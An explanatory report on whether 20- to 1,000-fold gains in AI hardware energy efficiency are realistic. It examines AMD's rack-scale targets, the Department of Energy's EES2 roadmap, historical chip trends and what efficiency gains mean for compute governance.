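# Hardware efficiency targets for AI: whether 100-fold gains in performance per watt are realistic, and what they would mean for access to compute and its governance

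## What performance per watt measures, and why AI governance looks at chips

Performance per watt is the computing work a machine does each second, divided by the electrical power it draws. Engineers use it to compare processors, and it matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because training and running large models takes so much electricity. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *AI energy use* that the world's AI data centers had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. The chipmaker AMD, the US Department of Energy and a group of researchers have set targets of 20-fold to 1,000-fold gains in the efficiency of AI hardware.

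AI hardware consists mainly of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers use them for training, which creates a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers. People in the field call computing power "compute". Several governments now regulate AI partly by counting compute or by controlling who may buy the chips, so a large change in what a chip can do per unit of electricity matters for these rules as well as for electricity bills.

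### From operations per second to operations per joule

The basic unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. Chipmakers quote speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Since a watt is one joule of energy per second, the seconds cancel when speed is divided by power:

FLOP/s ÷ watts = (FLOP/s) ÷ (joules/s) = FLOP per joule

Performance per watt is equivalent to work per unit of energy. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lists Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, at about 990 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) per second and a rated power of about 700 watts. That comes to 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule, or about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

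The same chip has other, equally correct figures for other number formats. Epoch AI's table of chip specifications lists the H100 at 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, or roughly 0.1 trillion per joule. On 8-bit integers, the same chip with the same power supply reaches about 2.8 trillion per joule, almost thirty times as many. The difference comes partly from the shorter numbers, which need less circuitry and less memory traffic, and partly from circuits that Nvidia dedicated to multiplying matrices in the shorter formats. Comparing an old chip at 16 bits with a new one at 4 bits therefore mixes a hardware improvement with a change in the task, and the change in task counts as a gain only if the model still works well with coarser numbers.

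All of these figures are theoretical peaks. Epoch AI estimated that developers reach between 20% and 70% of peak performance in training, depending on the model and how they spread it over many chips. The wattages are power ratings, which indicate how much heat a cooling system must be able to remove, and average consumption is usually lower. An H100 that sustained 40% of its peak performance while drawing its full 700 watts would deliver under 0.6 trillion FLOP per joule.

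Performance per watt also depends on whether one counts the power used by the chip alone, a whole rack (a cabinet of accelerators with their processors, memory and network links), or the entire facility, including cooling and power conversion. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that GPUs account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centers, and *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) also puts the chips' share below half. If GPUs use 40% of the power, a facility whose H100s run at 40% of their peak gets about 0.23 trillion FLOP from each joule it uses, a sixth of the figure on the chip's specification sheet.

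The boundary also limits what a better chip can achieve. If chips use 40% of a site's energy and become 100 times more efficient while nothing else changes, the energy for a given job falls from 100 units to 60.4, a gain of less than twofold. This understates the likely gain, because chips that give off less heat need less cooling, but a 100-fold gain for a facility would also require large savings in networking, memory and cooling.

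### Arithmetic, memory and tokens

A chip uses energy for arithmetic and for moving numbers to where the arithmetic happens. The usual reference is a set of measurements that the engineer Mark Horowitz published in 2014. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) reports from them that a floating-point operation used 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules on the chips of the time, while fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip used 1,300 to 2,600. Newer parts have narrowed the gap only somewhat. The paper gives 1.31 picojoules for a 32-bit operation on a more recent manufacturing process, and 250 to 450 for an access to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory beside AI accelerators. The H100 can average 0.7 picojoules per operation only because, in favorable work, it reuses each number it fetches many times.

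Specialists do not quite agree on whether data movement or computation uses more energy in practice. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), Vivienne Sze of MIT said that data movement dominates AI's energy consumption. William Dally of Nvidia said that computation accounted for most of the energy demand because communication had become more efficient. Dally was answering a question about clusters of GPUs used for training, where chips reuse data heavily, so the two statements may conflict less than they seem.

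Inference on a language model is where data movement weighs most. Such a model produces its output in tokens, units of text roughly the size of a word fragment, and people who run models care about tokens per joule more than FLOP per joule. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, explain why the two can part company. A model reads a user's prompt in one parallel pass, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to stream the model's parameters from memory again. Speed is capped by whichever is smaller, the chip's peak arithmetic rate or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations it performs on each byte:

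achievable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × FLOP per byte)

The H100 can read about 3.3 trillion bytes per second from memory, so it needs about 300 operations per byte to reach its 16-bit peak. Writing an answer for a single user takes about one operation per byte, because each two-byte parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The chip then runs at around a three-hundredth of its rated speed, so its rated FLOP per joule is a poor guide to the electricity used per token.

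*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) works out the energy for a small model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits. Each token requires reading 14 billion bytes, and at 20 picojoules per bit, a figure for the kind of memory found in phones and laptops, the reading alone takes 2.24 joules. The arithmetic for that token, some 14 billion operations, would take about 0.01 joules at the H100's rated efficiency. The paper treats the 2.24 joules as a floor that no improvement in arithmetic can lower, which is right for one user at a time. But an operator who serves 32 users together reads the parameters once for all of them and brings the cost of that reading to 0.07 joules per token. Storing the parameters in 4 bits would cut it by a further factor of four. (Each conversation also has its own store of earlier text, which the chip must reread for every token and which this sharing does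 not reduce.)

Tokens per joule can rise several-fold on unchanged hardware, and it can lag behind FLOP per joule when a new chip adds arithmetic without adding bandwidth. It compares machines fairly only if they run the same model at the same quality. Measures of computing capacity can also differ widely. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, on an index that includes memory and communication between chips, while capacity counted only in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Measures per task include changes in the models too. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes efficiency per AI task as improving at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy, which is a much broader claim than one about FLOP per joule.

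### How fast chips have improved

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), by Robi Rahman, is the source of the most quoted historical rate. It finds that rated 16-bit performance per watt in leading GPUs and TPUs doubles about every two years. The most efficient chips in the data then were Meta's MTIA, at 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt, and the H100, at 1.4 trillion.

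Epoch AI's earlier study, from 2023, found slower progress, with the efficiency of GPUs used in machine learning doubling every 3.0 years (range 2.7 to 3.3), or about 26% a year. The number format explains much of the difference. The older figure measures 32-bit performance across 43 chips, and 32-bit arithmetic is no longer the main focus of AI chip designers. In Epoch AI's table, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 is slightly slower than the H100 at 32 bits (62 trillion operations per second against 67 trillion) but more than twice as fast at 16 bits. A trend based on 32-bit performance misses most of that progress. The two estimates also use different sets of chips. The 2024 figure tracks the leading chips, while the 2023 figure covers the wider group of accelerators used in notable experiments.

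Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, is the newest source, but it is harder to use because two of its figures are inconsistent. It gives an improvement of roughly 40% a year and a doubling time of about 2.7 years. Growth of 40% a year would double performance per watt in 2.1 years, and doubling in 2.7 years takes growth of 29%. The 2.7 may be left over from the 2023 study, which gave the same figure for GPUs in general. According to the same page, the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as Nvidia's A100 of 2020, which is 32% a year over four years. For a fixed number format, 40% therefore looks like the upper end of the evidence, and a target that seems hard to reach at that rate would seem harder at the lower ones.

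Dally gave a much larger figure at the National Academies workshop, where he said the efficiency of AI hardware rose 1,250-fold between 2012 and 2024, or 81% a year. Growth of 40% a year would give only a 57-fold gain over the same period. The remaining factor of about 22 is close to the gain from shorter number formats, since Epoch AI found that accelerators with 4-bit support run on average 18 times faster in that format than at 32 bits. Dally also attributed the gains to number formats and said they had not come from smaller transistors. But he called the gains from number representation largely exhausted, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below the 4 to 8 bits now in common use.

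Performance per dollar is a separate measure from performance per watt. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, weighting each chip by what buyers spent on it. Over the longer run the two measures have improved at similar rates, but they need not. Performance per dollar matters more to most buyers because, as Ostrovsky notes, electricity costs little compared with the hardware. A laboratory that could not afford the old chip still cannot afford a new one that uses half the energy per operation but sells for twice the price.

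### Putting the targets on one scale

An efficiency target sets a multiple and a deadline, which together determine the yearly rate of improvement needed. A gain of G over n years requires a rate of G^(1/n) − 1. The table gives this rate for four targets, along with the gain that a steady 40% a year would produce over the same period.

| Gain | Period | Yearly improvement needed | Doubling time | Gain at 40% a year |
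|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 20 years | 41% | 2.0 years | about 840-fold |
| 100-fold | 10 years | 58% | 1.5 years | 29-fold |
| 20-fold | 6 years | 65% | 1.4 years | 7.5-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 10 years | 100% | 1.0 year | 29-fold |

The difficulty of a target depends on its deadline as well as its size. A 1,000-fold gain over 20 years requires leading chips to sustain a rate of improvement only slightly above their recent pace, while a 20-fold gain in six years requires a clear acceleration. A 100-fold gain takes about 13.7 years at 40% a year and about 20 years at 26%, Epoch AI's older estimate. At the slower rate, the gain after 20 years would be about a tenth of the 1,000-fold target.

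These comparisons hold only when the figures measure the same thing. The 40% rate is for single chips at their rated peak in one number format. A target that counts whole racks, allows shorter number formats, or includes better software can be met in more ways, so meeting it would show less about the underlying hardware.

### Why compute attracts governance

Compute governance is the use of control over computing power, or of information about it, to steer the development of AI. Unlike data, algorithms and trained models, hardware is not easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the standard account of why anyone would govern AI this way, identifies four properties that make compute a practical tool for policymakers: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain.

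Large AI sites are detectable because they hold thousands of chips, occupy industrial buildings and draw a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s that would need more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Detectability is the property that efficiency affects most directly. If chips became 100 times more efficient, the same computation would need about a quarter of a megawatt, roughly what 200 American homes use on average, and would be far easier to hide. So far developers have used efficiency gains to build larger projects, and Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Even now, owners can hide a site underground or inside another industrial facility, and an inspector who finds a data center still does not know what is running there.

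Compute is excludable because anyone who wants to use a chip must own it or rent it from an owner, who can refuse. A chip working for one user is also unavailable to others, unlike a published algorithm, which any number of people can use. Exclusion is imperfect because chips can be smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that computing power equal to 660,000 H100s had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025. Exclusion is also much weaker for inference than for training, because a few dozen chips or fewer may be enough to run one copy of a model that took many thousands to train.

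Compute is quantifiable because regulators can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, which they cannot do for researchers' talent. The number of operations used in training can also serve as a rough measure of the model. Analysts often convert mixed stocks of hardware into H100-equivalents, units of capacity equal to one H100. But the H100's thirtyfold spread between number formats affects these measures as well as efficiency, so a rule that counts operations has to specify the format. Sastry and colleagues note that methods for measuring training compute are not yet fully standardized, and they list progress in hardware and algorithms among the problems that could weaken compute governance over time.

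Finally, few firms make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply most of the high-bandwidth memory. Chip design has become somewhat less concentrated since Sastry and colleagues wrote. They put Nvidia's share of the market for data-center GPUs at more than 90%. Epoch AI's broader count, which includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, put Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about two thirds in late 2025. Huawei, whose chips were about 6% of those sold that year, uses a separate manufacturing chain that it built up after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

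## AMD's targets: 30-fold by 2025, 20-fold by 2030 and 100-fold with software

AMD, which competes with Nvidia in designing accelerators, announced the 20-fold target in June 2025 (AMD, 2025). It said at the same time that it had beaten its earlier goal of a 30-fold gain between 2020 and 2025. The two goals measure different things, and neither is quite the same as the FLOP per joule from a chip's specification sheet.

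### The 30-fold goal

The first goal applied to a node, a server with one central processor (CPU) and four accelerators. According to AMD's *Advancing Data Center Sustainability*, the company measured how fast each node multiplied large matrices, at 64 bits for scientific computing and in shorter formats, such as 16-bit, for AI training. It divided the speed by the node's rated power, after allowing for idle time and for the electricity a data center uses for cooling and power conversion. It then averaged the results for the two uses, weighting each by the electricity such machines were expected to use worldwide in 2025. AI training accounted for 29.8 of the 34.3 terawatt-hours, so it received 87% of the weight.

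By 2025 the score had reached 37.85, which AMD rounds to 38. On average, it slightly more than doubled each year. It rose 3.9-fold in the first year, when AMD replaced the MI50 accelerator in its baseline node with the MI100, and then grew by about 76% a year from 2021 onward.

Multiplying large matrices suits an accelerator best, and the score did not directly count faster memory or faster links between servers. The score also follows a chip's rated efficiency only loosely. Between 2024 and 2025, AMD kept the same generation of CPU and replaced the MI300X accelerator with the MI355X, and the score rose by a third, from 28.3 to 37.9. AMD's MI300X data sheet lists 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 750 watts, and SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X* gives 2,516 trillion at 1,400 watts for the MI355X. Peak 16-bit performance per watt therefore rose by only 3%. The rest of the gain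 must come from running closer to the peak, from spreading the CPU's power over more work, or from a shorter number format. AMD does not list the format used for each year's score.

AMD also updated the electricity weights every year, and the growth of AI shifted them toward AI training. This shift also raised the score if AI training became energy-efficient faster than scientific computing did, which is likely given the direction of chip design.

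### What the 20-fold goal counts

The second goal covers a whole rack and runs from 2024 to 2030. The baseline is a rack of nodes built with the MI300X, a chip AMD considers comparable to Nvidia's H100. For each later year, AMD specifies a typical rack, with its accelerators, CPUs, memory, network switches and storage, and adds up the parts' power ratings, which its engineers estimate where none are published. The total includes fans and pumps inside the rack but not the equipment that supplies cold air or water from outside, so changes in how much outside cooling a rack needs don't affect the result.

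Performance is a blend of three quantities, each expressed as a multiple of its 2024 value: arithmetic speed (F), memory bandwidth (M) and the bandwidth of the links that join the accelerators in a rack (N). AMD weights them separately for training and inference:

| | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Network bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Inference, 2025 version | 45% | 32.5% | 22.5% |
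| Inference, 2026 version | 35% | 50% | 15% |

Training and inference then count equally. If AMD takes simple weighted averages, which is the natural reading of its description, and P is the rack's power relative to 2024, the current score is:

score = [½ (0.70 F + 0.10 M + 0.20 N) + ½ (0.35 F + 0.50 M + 0.15 N)] ÷ P

F differs between the training and inference halves because the two use different mixes of number formats. Overall, arithmetic accounts for 52.5% of the weight, memory for 30% and the network for 17.5%.

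Counting bandwidth makes sense because inference depends heavily on memory. But it means a rack could score 20 with less than a 20-fold gain in operations per joule if bandwidth improved by more, although AMD describes the expected benefit as "20x more compute, measured in FLOPs per watt". AMD also chose an equal split between training and inference, and a company that mainly serves finished models would get a different figure from the same racks.

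For arithmetic, AMD uses the speed its chips sustain in tests instead of their theoretical peak. *Posts by Evan Masters*, on AMD's developer blog, defines this "max-achievable" figure as the highest sustained speed found by testing a range of matrix sizes. In October 2026 Masters added a "typical attained" figure, which uses a representative set of sizes chosen before the test. The 2030 goal uses the max-achievable figure, so it assumes each chip's best case. For bandwidth, AMD uses published peaks and says delivered values are usually within 10% of them.

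### Progress through 2026

AMD's plan called for a score of 1.9 in 2025 and 3.2 in 2026. The company reports 1.7 and 4.0, so it fell behind in the first year and moved ahead in the second. Reaching 20 from 4.0 takes another fivefold gain in four years, or about 50% a year. At the 40% a year that Epoch AI found for leading chips, AMD would get to about 15. (AMD says the goal exceeds the industry's trend since 2018 almost threefold, which implies a trend of around 37% a year.)

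The 2026 figure is an estimate for Helios, a rack that holds 72 of AMD's new MI455X accelerators. AMD (2026) published it in August, before full performance measurements for the chip existed. The company combined the measurements it had with modeled values that its chief technologist approved. It expects the final result to be within 5% of the estimate, which would put the score between 3.8 and 4.2, still above plan.

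The year assigned to each rack matters more. AMD says each year's rack reflects an accelerator in common use at the time, but according to The Next Web's *AMD's Helios puts 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4* (2026), Helios was due to ship only as engineering samples in late 2026, with mass production in the second quarter of 2027. AMD's plan for 2027 is a 5.2-fold gain. If Helios is dated by when customers can buy it in quantity, AMD is probably close to its schedule or somewhat behind it.

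AMD also changed the weights for inference in the year it reported the jump, citing experience with newer racks and models. The change seems to have lowered its score, because it moved weight from arithmetic to memory bandwidth, and arithmetic has grown faster on the new chip. Based on the chips' rated figures, the old weights would have given the 2026 rack a score 5% to 7% higher.

### How much of the gain comes from shorter numbers

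AMD's performance figures assume that AI developers will keep moving to shorter number formats, and the company publishes the mixture it assumes for each year:

| Share of operations | Training, 2024 | Training, 2026 | Inference, 2024 | Inference, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93% | 65% | 66% | 15% |
| 8-bit | 7% | 32% | 34% | 45% |
| 4-bit | 0% | 3% | 0% | 40% |

The share of inference done in 16-bit arithmetic falls from two thirds to less than a sixth in two years. The table also includes a row for new formats, so far at zero, which leaves room for formats with even fewer bits before 2030.

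The specifications of the chips show why this matters. AMD lists the MI455X at 5.03 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits, 20.13 at 8 bits and 40.26 at 4 bits. Its power rating is undisclosed, but ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts it somewhere above 2,000 watts. Dividing by 2,000 gives an upper limit on the chip's peak efficiency:

| Accelerator | Power | 16-bit (trillion FLOP per joule) | 8-bit | 4-bit |
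|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X (2024) | 750 W | 1.7 | 3.5 | none |
| MI355X (2025) | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| MI455X (2026) | over 2,000 W | under 2.5 | under 10.1 | under 20.1 |

The peak efficiency of AMD's accelerators at 16 bits rose by at most 44% in two years, or 20% a year, which is half the historical rate for leading chips. At 8 bits it rose by up to 2.9-fold, because the new chip is four times as fast as its predecessor in that format but only twice as fast at 16 bits. Comparing across formats makes the gains look even larger. In TechRadar's *Same compute, fewer resources*, the MI455X has 7.7 to 15.4 times the floating-point performance of the MI300X. The upper figure compares 4-bit arithmetic on the new chip with 8-bit on the old one, while the ratio at 16 bits is 3.8.

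AMD does not say how much of its score comes from number formats, but its two sets of figures allow an estimate. If the percentages are shares of the operations performed, the average speed of one accelerator in inference rises about tenfold between 2024 and 2026. The chip's higher 16-bit speed contributes a factor of 3.8, and shorter number formats contribute a factor of 2.7. In training, the gain is fivefold, and formats contribute a factor of 1.3. Applying AMD's weights to these gains, the 4.4-fold gain in memory bandwidth and the fourfold gain in network bandwidth gives a score 1.4 times as high as if both racks did all their arithmetic at 16 bits. If the percentages are shares of running time instead, the factor is 1.8.

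By this estimate, the fourfold gain would have been between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold without the shorter formats. Of the two doublings that make up a fourfold gain, the formats account for between about half of one and nearly a whole one. The estimate is rough because it uses rated peak speeds where AMD uses sustained speeds, and because it assumes that a rack draws the same power in every format.

Much of the remainder has little to do with more efficient 16-bit arithmetic, as the 2025 result shows. With AMD's weights and mixture of formats, the MI355X's rated figures are 1.8 to 1.9 times those of the MI300X, but its power rating is also 1.9 times as high, so the ratings alone would mean no gain in efficiency. A score of 1.7 requires chips that sustain more of their peak than the MI300X did, or a rack whose other parts use less power for each unit of work. Both would be real savings for a customer,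 but they are limited because a chip cannot exceed its peak and overhead cannot fall below zero.

Developers may also not adopt smaller number formats as AMD assumes. For training, AMD extrapolates from Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), which found that the last two 16-bit formats each reached half of new models by about their third year. On that pattern, 8-bit training could become standard around 2028. Epoch AI is less sure about 4-bit training, where keeping runs stable remains difficult. It could identify the training format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and its evidence is thin for the best-known developers, many of which publish few details. For inference, AMD relies on industry guidance and its own engineers' judgment. If formats stop shrinking, as some chip designers expect, this part of the gain will not be repeated.

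### From 570 racks to two

AMD illustrates the goal with a training run of 9.87 × 10^24 operations, its estimate for a typical notable model of 2025, completed in two weeks. On 2024 hardware the run needs about 570 racks and 9.0 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. On AMD's projected 2030 hardware it needs about two racks and 450 megawatt-hours (MWh). Two weeks are 336 hours, or 1.21 million seconds, which is enough to work out what each rack does:

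- 2024 work: 9.87 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ 1.21 million seconds ÷ 570 racks ≈ 14 quadrillion FLOP/s per rack
- 2024 power: 9.0 GWh ÷ 336 hours ÷ 570 racks ≈ 47 kilowatts per rack
- 2030 power: 450 MWh ÷ 336 hours ÷ 2 racks ≈ 670 kilowatts per rack

Each 2030 rack would do 285 times the work of a 2024 rack on about 14.25 times the power, making it about 20 times as efficient. TechRadar inferred the same increase in power. The same work would therefore need 1/285 as many racks but 1/20 as much energy, because AMD expects to pack far more silicon into each rack. Helios already draws upwards of 245 kilowatts, according to ServeTheHome, which is about five times as much as the baseline rack.

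Two cabinets drawing 670 kilowatts each would take up less floor space than 570 drawing 47 kilowatts each, but they would need liquid cooling and much heavier power delivery. The whole run would draw 1.3 megawatts instead of 27, and the building would be easier to conceal than the electricity supply.

In the example, efficiency rises from 0.30 trillion to 6.1 trillion FLOP per joule. The first number is far below the MI300X's rated 1.7 trillion because it reflects sustained speed and the power of the whole rack. The second depends on AMD applying the full factor of 20 to a training run, although that factor is an average over training and inference and includes bandwidth. Inference has probably gained more than training so far, since it has moved to short number formats faster. If that continues, the energy for a training run will fall by less than 20-fold even if AMD meets its goal.

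AMD also expects the carbon emissions of the run to fall 28-fold, from about 3,900 tonnes to 140. The extra factor of 1.4 comes from cleaner electricity rather than the racks. The International Energy Agency projects that emissions from electricity will fall from 434 to 312 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

The example has changed since AMD first published it. In a 2025 version of AMD's *Advancing Data Center Sustainability*, a run of 10^25 operations took a month on 276 racks and used about 7 GWh, which implies that a baseline rack draws about 35 kilowatts. The 2026 version implies 47 kilowatts for nearly the same speed, so the 2024 hardware now appears to use about 30% more energy per operation than in the 2025 version. AMD does not explain the difference, which may affect only the example. But if AMD also used the revised baseline in its progress score, the 4.0 reported for 2026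 would have been about 3.1 on the original baseline, just under the plan.

### From 20-fold to 100-fold

AMD's 100-fold figure comes from the same 2025 text. AMD wrote that its 20-fold goal covers what it controls directly (hardware and system design), and that software developers could add a gain of "up to 5x" over the same period. Multiplying the two, AMD concluded that the energy efficiency of training a typical AI model "could improve by as much as 100x by 2030". The August 2026 version keeps the 20-fold goal but omits the 100-fold estimate.

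A 100-fold gain in six years requires improvement of 115% a year, faster than any of the four targets compared earlier. Hardware would have to improve by 65% a year and software by 31%. AMD bases its software estimate on a regression on models' accuracy on standard test questions divided by their number of parameters. Designs such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, improved this ratio quickly enough to suggest about fivefold progress by 2030.

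Accuracy per parameter is an odd basis for a claim about training energy. The number of operations in a training run depends on the model's size and the amount of text it learns from, and developers can make a small model more accurate by training it for longer. A fivefold gain in accuracy per parameter could therefore come with a much smaller energy saving, or none.

AMD may also be counting one gain twice. In its main text, it attributes the factor of five to smarter algorithms and "lower-precision approaches", but it already assumes in its hardware goal that models will use shorter number formats. The footnote on the factor of five mentions only algorithms and model designs, so the calculation may count the formats only once. If AMD included them in both factors, the combined 100-fold figure is too high.

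The 100-fold figure measures something different from the 20-fold one. The 20-fold goal is for the work a rack does per joule, while the 100-fold figure adds software gains and measures the energy needed to reach a given model quality. A developer could get the software gains on old hardware. AMD had also made an earlier 100-fold claim. When it had reached 28-fold on the way to its 30-fold goal, Shilov reported in *AMD shares 30x25 progress* that the company saw a path to a 100-fold gain by 2027, apparently counted from 2020.

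### A vendor's own yardstick

AMD chose the baseline, the weights, the number formats and the typical rack for each year, and it sells the product being scored. Its companywide bonus is also tied to progress on efficiency, chief sustainability officer Justin Murrill told Trellis in *AMD, NVIDIA raise bar on AI energy efficiency*. In Tom's Hardware's *AMD claims its 2026 rack-scale AI solution is 4X more energy efficient*, Anton Shilov pointed out that the figures are estimates, not benchmark results, and that measuring whole racks gives AMD a lot of freedom in how it improves them.

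AMD's main answer is that it involved Jonathan Koomey, who is known for his research on the energy use of computing. AMD commissioned him to analyze the industry's history and the company's projections, and then to refine the method for the 2030 goal. He had also endorsed the method for the first goal. Koomey told Trellis that AMD was being "very transparent about what it will take" and that the systems-level view was appropriate. His reputation gives some assurance that the method is sensible, but he is not an independent auditor of the results, since he helped design the measure for a client and AMD's own chief technologist approved the modeled data for 2026.

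AMD's stronger defense is that it publishes its weights and its mix of number formats. Outsiders can therefore see that the revised weights probably lowered its score by a few percent, and can estimate how much shorter number formats contribute. AMD also reported missing its plan in 2025. It does not publish the power it assigns to each year's rack or the sustained speeds behind the 2026 score of 4.0, so nobody outside the company can reproduce that score. A metered comparison would do more to settle the matter than another review of the method. It would train or serve the same model to the same quality on an MI300X rack and on Helios, and measure the electricity at each rack's power supply.

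## The 1,000-fold goals of the US Department of Energy and of the AI+HW 2035 authors

AMD was also the first company to sign up to a much longer-range goal. In January 2022 the US Department of Energy (DOE) announced a goal of making microelectronics 1,000 times as energy-efficient within 20 years. In March 2026, 30 researchers from universities and technology companies set a 1,000-fold goal for AI within 10 years, but they also count improvements in the models.

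### Ten doublings in twenty years

DOE named its program Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2). It held the first pledge signing on September 20, 2022, according to SLAC (2024), the national laboratory in California that helps run the program.

The 1,000-fold figure is ten doublings, one every two years. Kaarsberg and Shankar (2024) took that pace from the industry's past in *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap*, a draft that DOE issued that August. Until about 2005, engineers who shrank a transistor could also lower its voltage and current, so a chip could hold twice as many transistors without using more power. Then current began to leak through the smallest parts, and efficiency improved more slowly.

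Kaarsberg and Shankar acknowledge that the program rests on the hypothesis that a simple shared goal will make companies compete. Their main evidence is that AMD raised its own goal to 100-fold by 2027 after signing. This is weak evidence because AMD was already setting such goals before it signed.

The steps are 10-fold by 2030, 100-fold by 2036 and 1,000-fold by 2043. Kaarsberg (2023), in *Welcome to EES2 and FINAL Roadmap Working Group Meeting #9*, expected the first tenfold gain to come from products already on sale or recently demonstrated, the second from applied research, and the third from basic research that was only starting, so the uncertainty grows with each step.

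The energy efficiency of AI accelerators has recently doubled about every two years, the pace EES2 calls for. The hard part will be sustaining that pace into the 2040s and across all of microelectronics.

### What the roadmap expects from each layer

The draft roadmap lists 55 technologies, which working groups from companies, laboratories and universities sorted by their place in a computer:

| Layer | Technologies | Main ideas | When they should matter most |
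|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and devices | 12 | Transistors that switch at lower voltage, carbon nanotubes, magnetic memory | Mid-term |
| Circuits and architectures | 16 | Computing inside or beside memory, chips built for one type of task, memory that holds data without power | Near term |
| Packaging | 19 | Memory stacked on processors, optical links, better heat removal | Near term |
| Algorithms and software | 8 | Methods that move less data, software for new kinds of chip | Throughout, especially the long term |

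Kaarsberg and Shankar first look for energy savings in the choice of instructions. The most energy-intensive instructions use about a million times as much energy as the least intensive, and AI inference can often use imprecise instructions that need little energy. For AI, this largely means using shorter number formats, which AMD already counts in its score.

Better transistors alone cannot deliver a 1,000-fold gain because they do little to reduce the energy used to fetch data from memory. In measurements that the draft reproduces, the energy of an 8-bit operation fell about fourfold between two manufacturing generations, from 0.03 picojoules to 0.007, but the energy of fetching data from external memory did not fall. This is why the working groups focus so heavily on packaging, and why Kaarsberg and Shankar think a 1,000-fold gain will probably require engineers to design software and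 every layer of hardware together, which they say nobody has yet fully done.

The scale on the chart of the 55 technologies runs up to a 10,000-fold improvement, but the factors cannot be multiplied together, because each one compares a new part with the part it would replace in a specific application. For example, a memory cell that is 100 times as efficient does not reduce the energy used for arithmetic.

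In August 2023 Kaarsberg announced the first EES2 research award, $4 million in federal money over 36 months for Sandia National Laboratories to develop a transistor that works at a third of the usual voltage. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the saving per switch would be about ninefold, which DOE rounds to ten. In her slide, Kaarsberg applies this tenfold saving to the power of the entire processor. The processor would save that much only if every circuit on the chip ran at the lower voltage, and even then the external memory would use as much energy as before.

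### What the signers promise

DOE and 20 other organizations signed in 2022. By the 2024 draft there were 65 signers, including Intel, IBM, Google, Microsoft, Micron, Arm and most of the large national laboratories. Nvidia and TSMC, the leading designer and the leading manufacturer of AI chips, are not on the draft's list of participants. Some newer signers are start-ups with a technology to promote, such as Snowcap Compute (superconducting chips) and Vaire Computing (circuits that recover part of the energy they use).

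Signers commit to little. In the version that the U.S. Department of Energy (2025) printed for a June 2025 ceremony, they agree to document past progress, publicize the initiative, help write the roadmap, coordinate research projects and explore forming an alliance. They do not accept an efficiency target or promise money. Kaarsberg and Shankar also say that they mean the listed technologies as benchmarks for developers to beat, and in no way as a government plan.

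The program also has no single baseline. The draft compares each technology with its current rival and gives no starting figure for microelectronics as a whole or for AI. Its chapter on benchmarking says that tests for the newest technologies are lacking and calls for a standard model of whole systems. DOE planned to agree on a set of metrics within eight months, set up a testing facility, and review progress every two years. Without an agreed starting figure, nobody will be able to say in 2030 whether the industry has met the 10-fold step.

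The roadmap has run late. SLAC's 2024 media kit still listed 2023 as the publication date, and Booth (2024), in *Energy Efficiency Scaling for 2 Decades (EES2) Roadmap for Computing*, gave June 2024. The engineering society IEEE published a version for computing, *Energy Efficiency Scaling for 2 Decades (EES2) R&D Roadmap*, by Kaarsberg, Ahmed and colleagues (2025). SLAC first advertised the roadmap's public release for the program's fourth anniversary, at Stanford on September 22, 2026. In a later notice, *EES2 4th Anniversary & Pledge Signing* (2026), it promised the executive summary.

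The organizers planned to pass 100 signers at the Stanford meeting, with Stanford as the hundredth, and to launch the alliance, which is meant to take over the roadmap from the government. SLAC's *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2) Initiative* (2026) listed Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, among the speakers. The published agenda included talks, panels and pledge signings, but no measurement of how much efficiency had improved since 2022.

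Still, the 1,000-fold goal has survived a change of government that many energy programs did not, though its justification has changed. In its original pledge, the U.S. Department of Energy warned that the energy use of microelectronics was becoming unsustainable, and Kaarsberg's 2023 slides opened with climate change. The 2025 pledge instead cites competitive innovation and national security.

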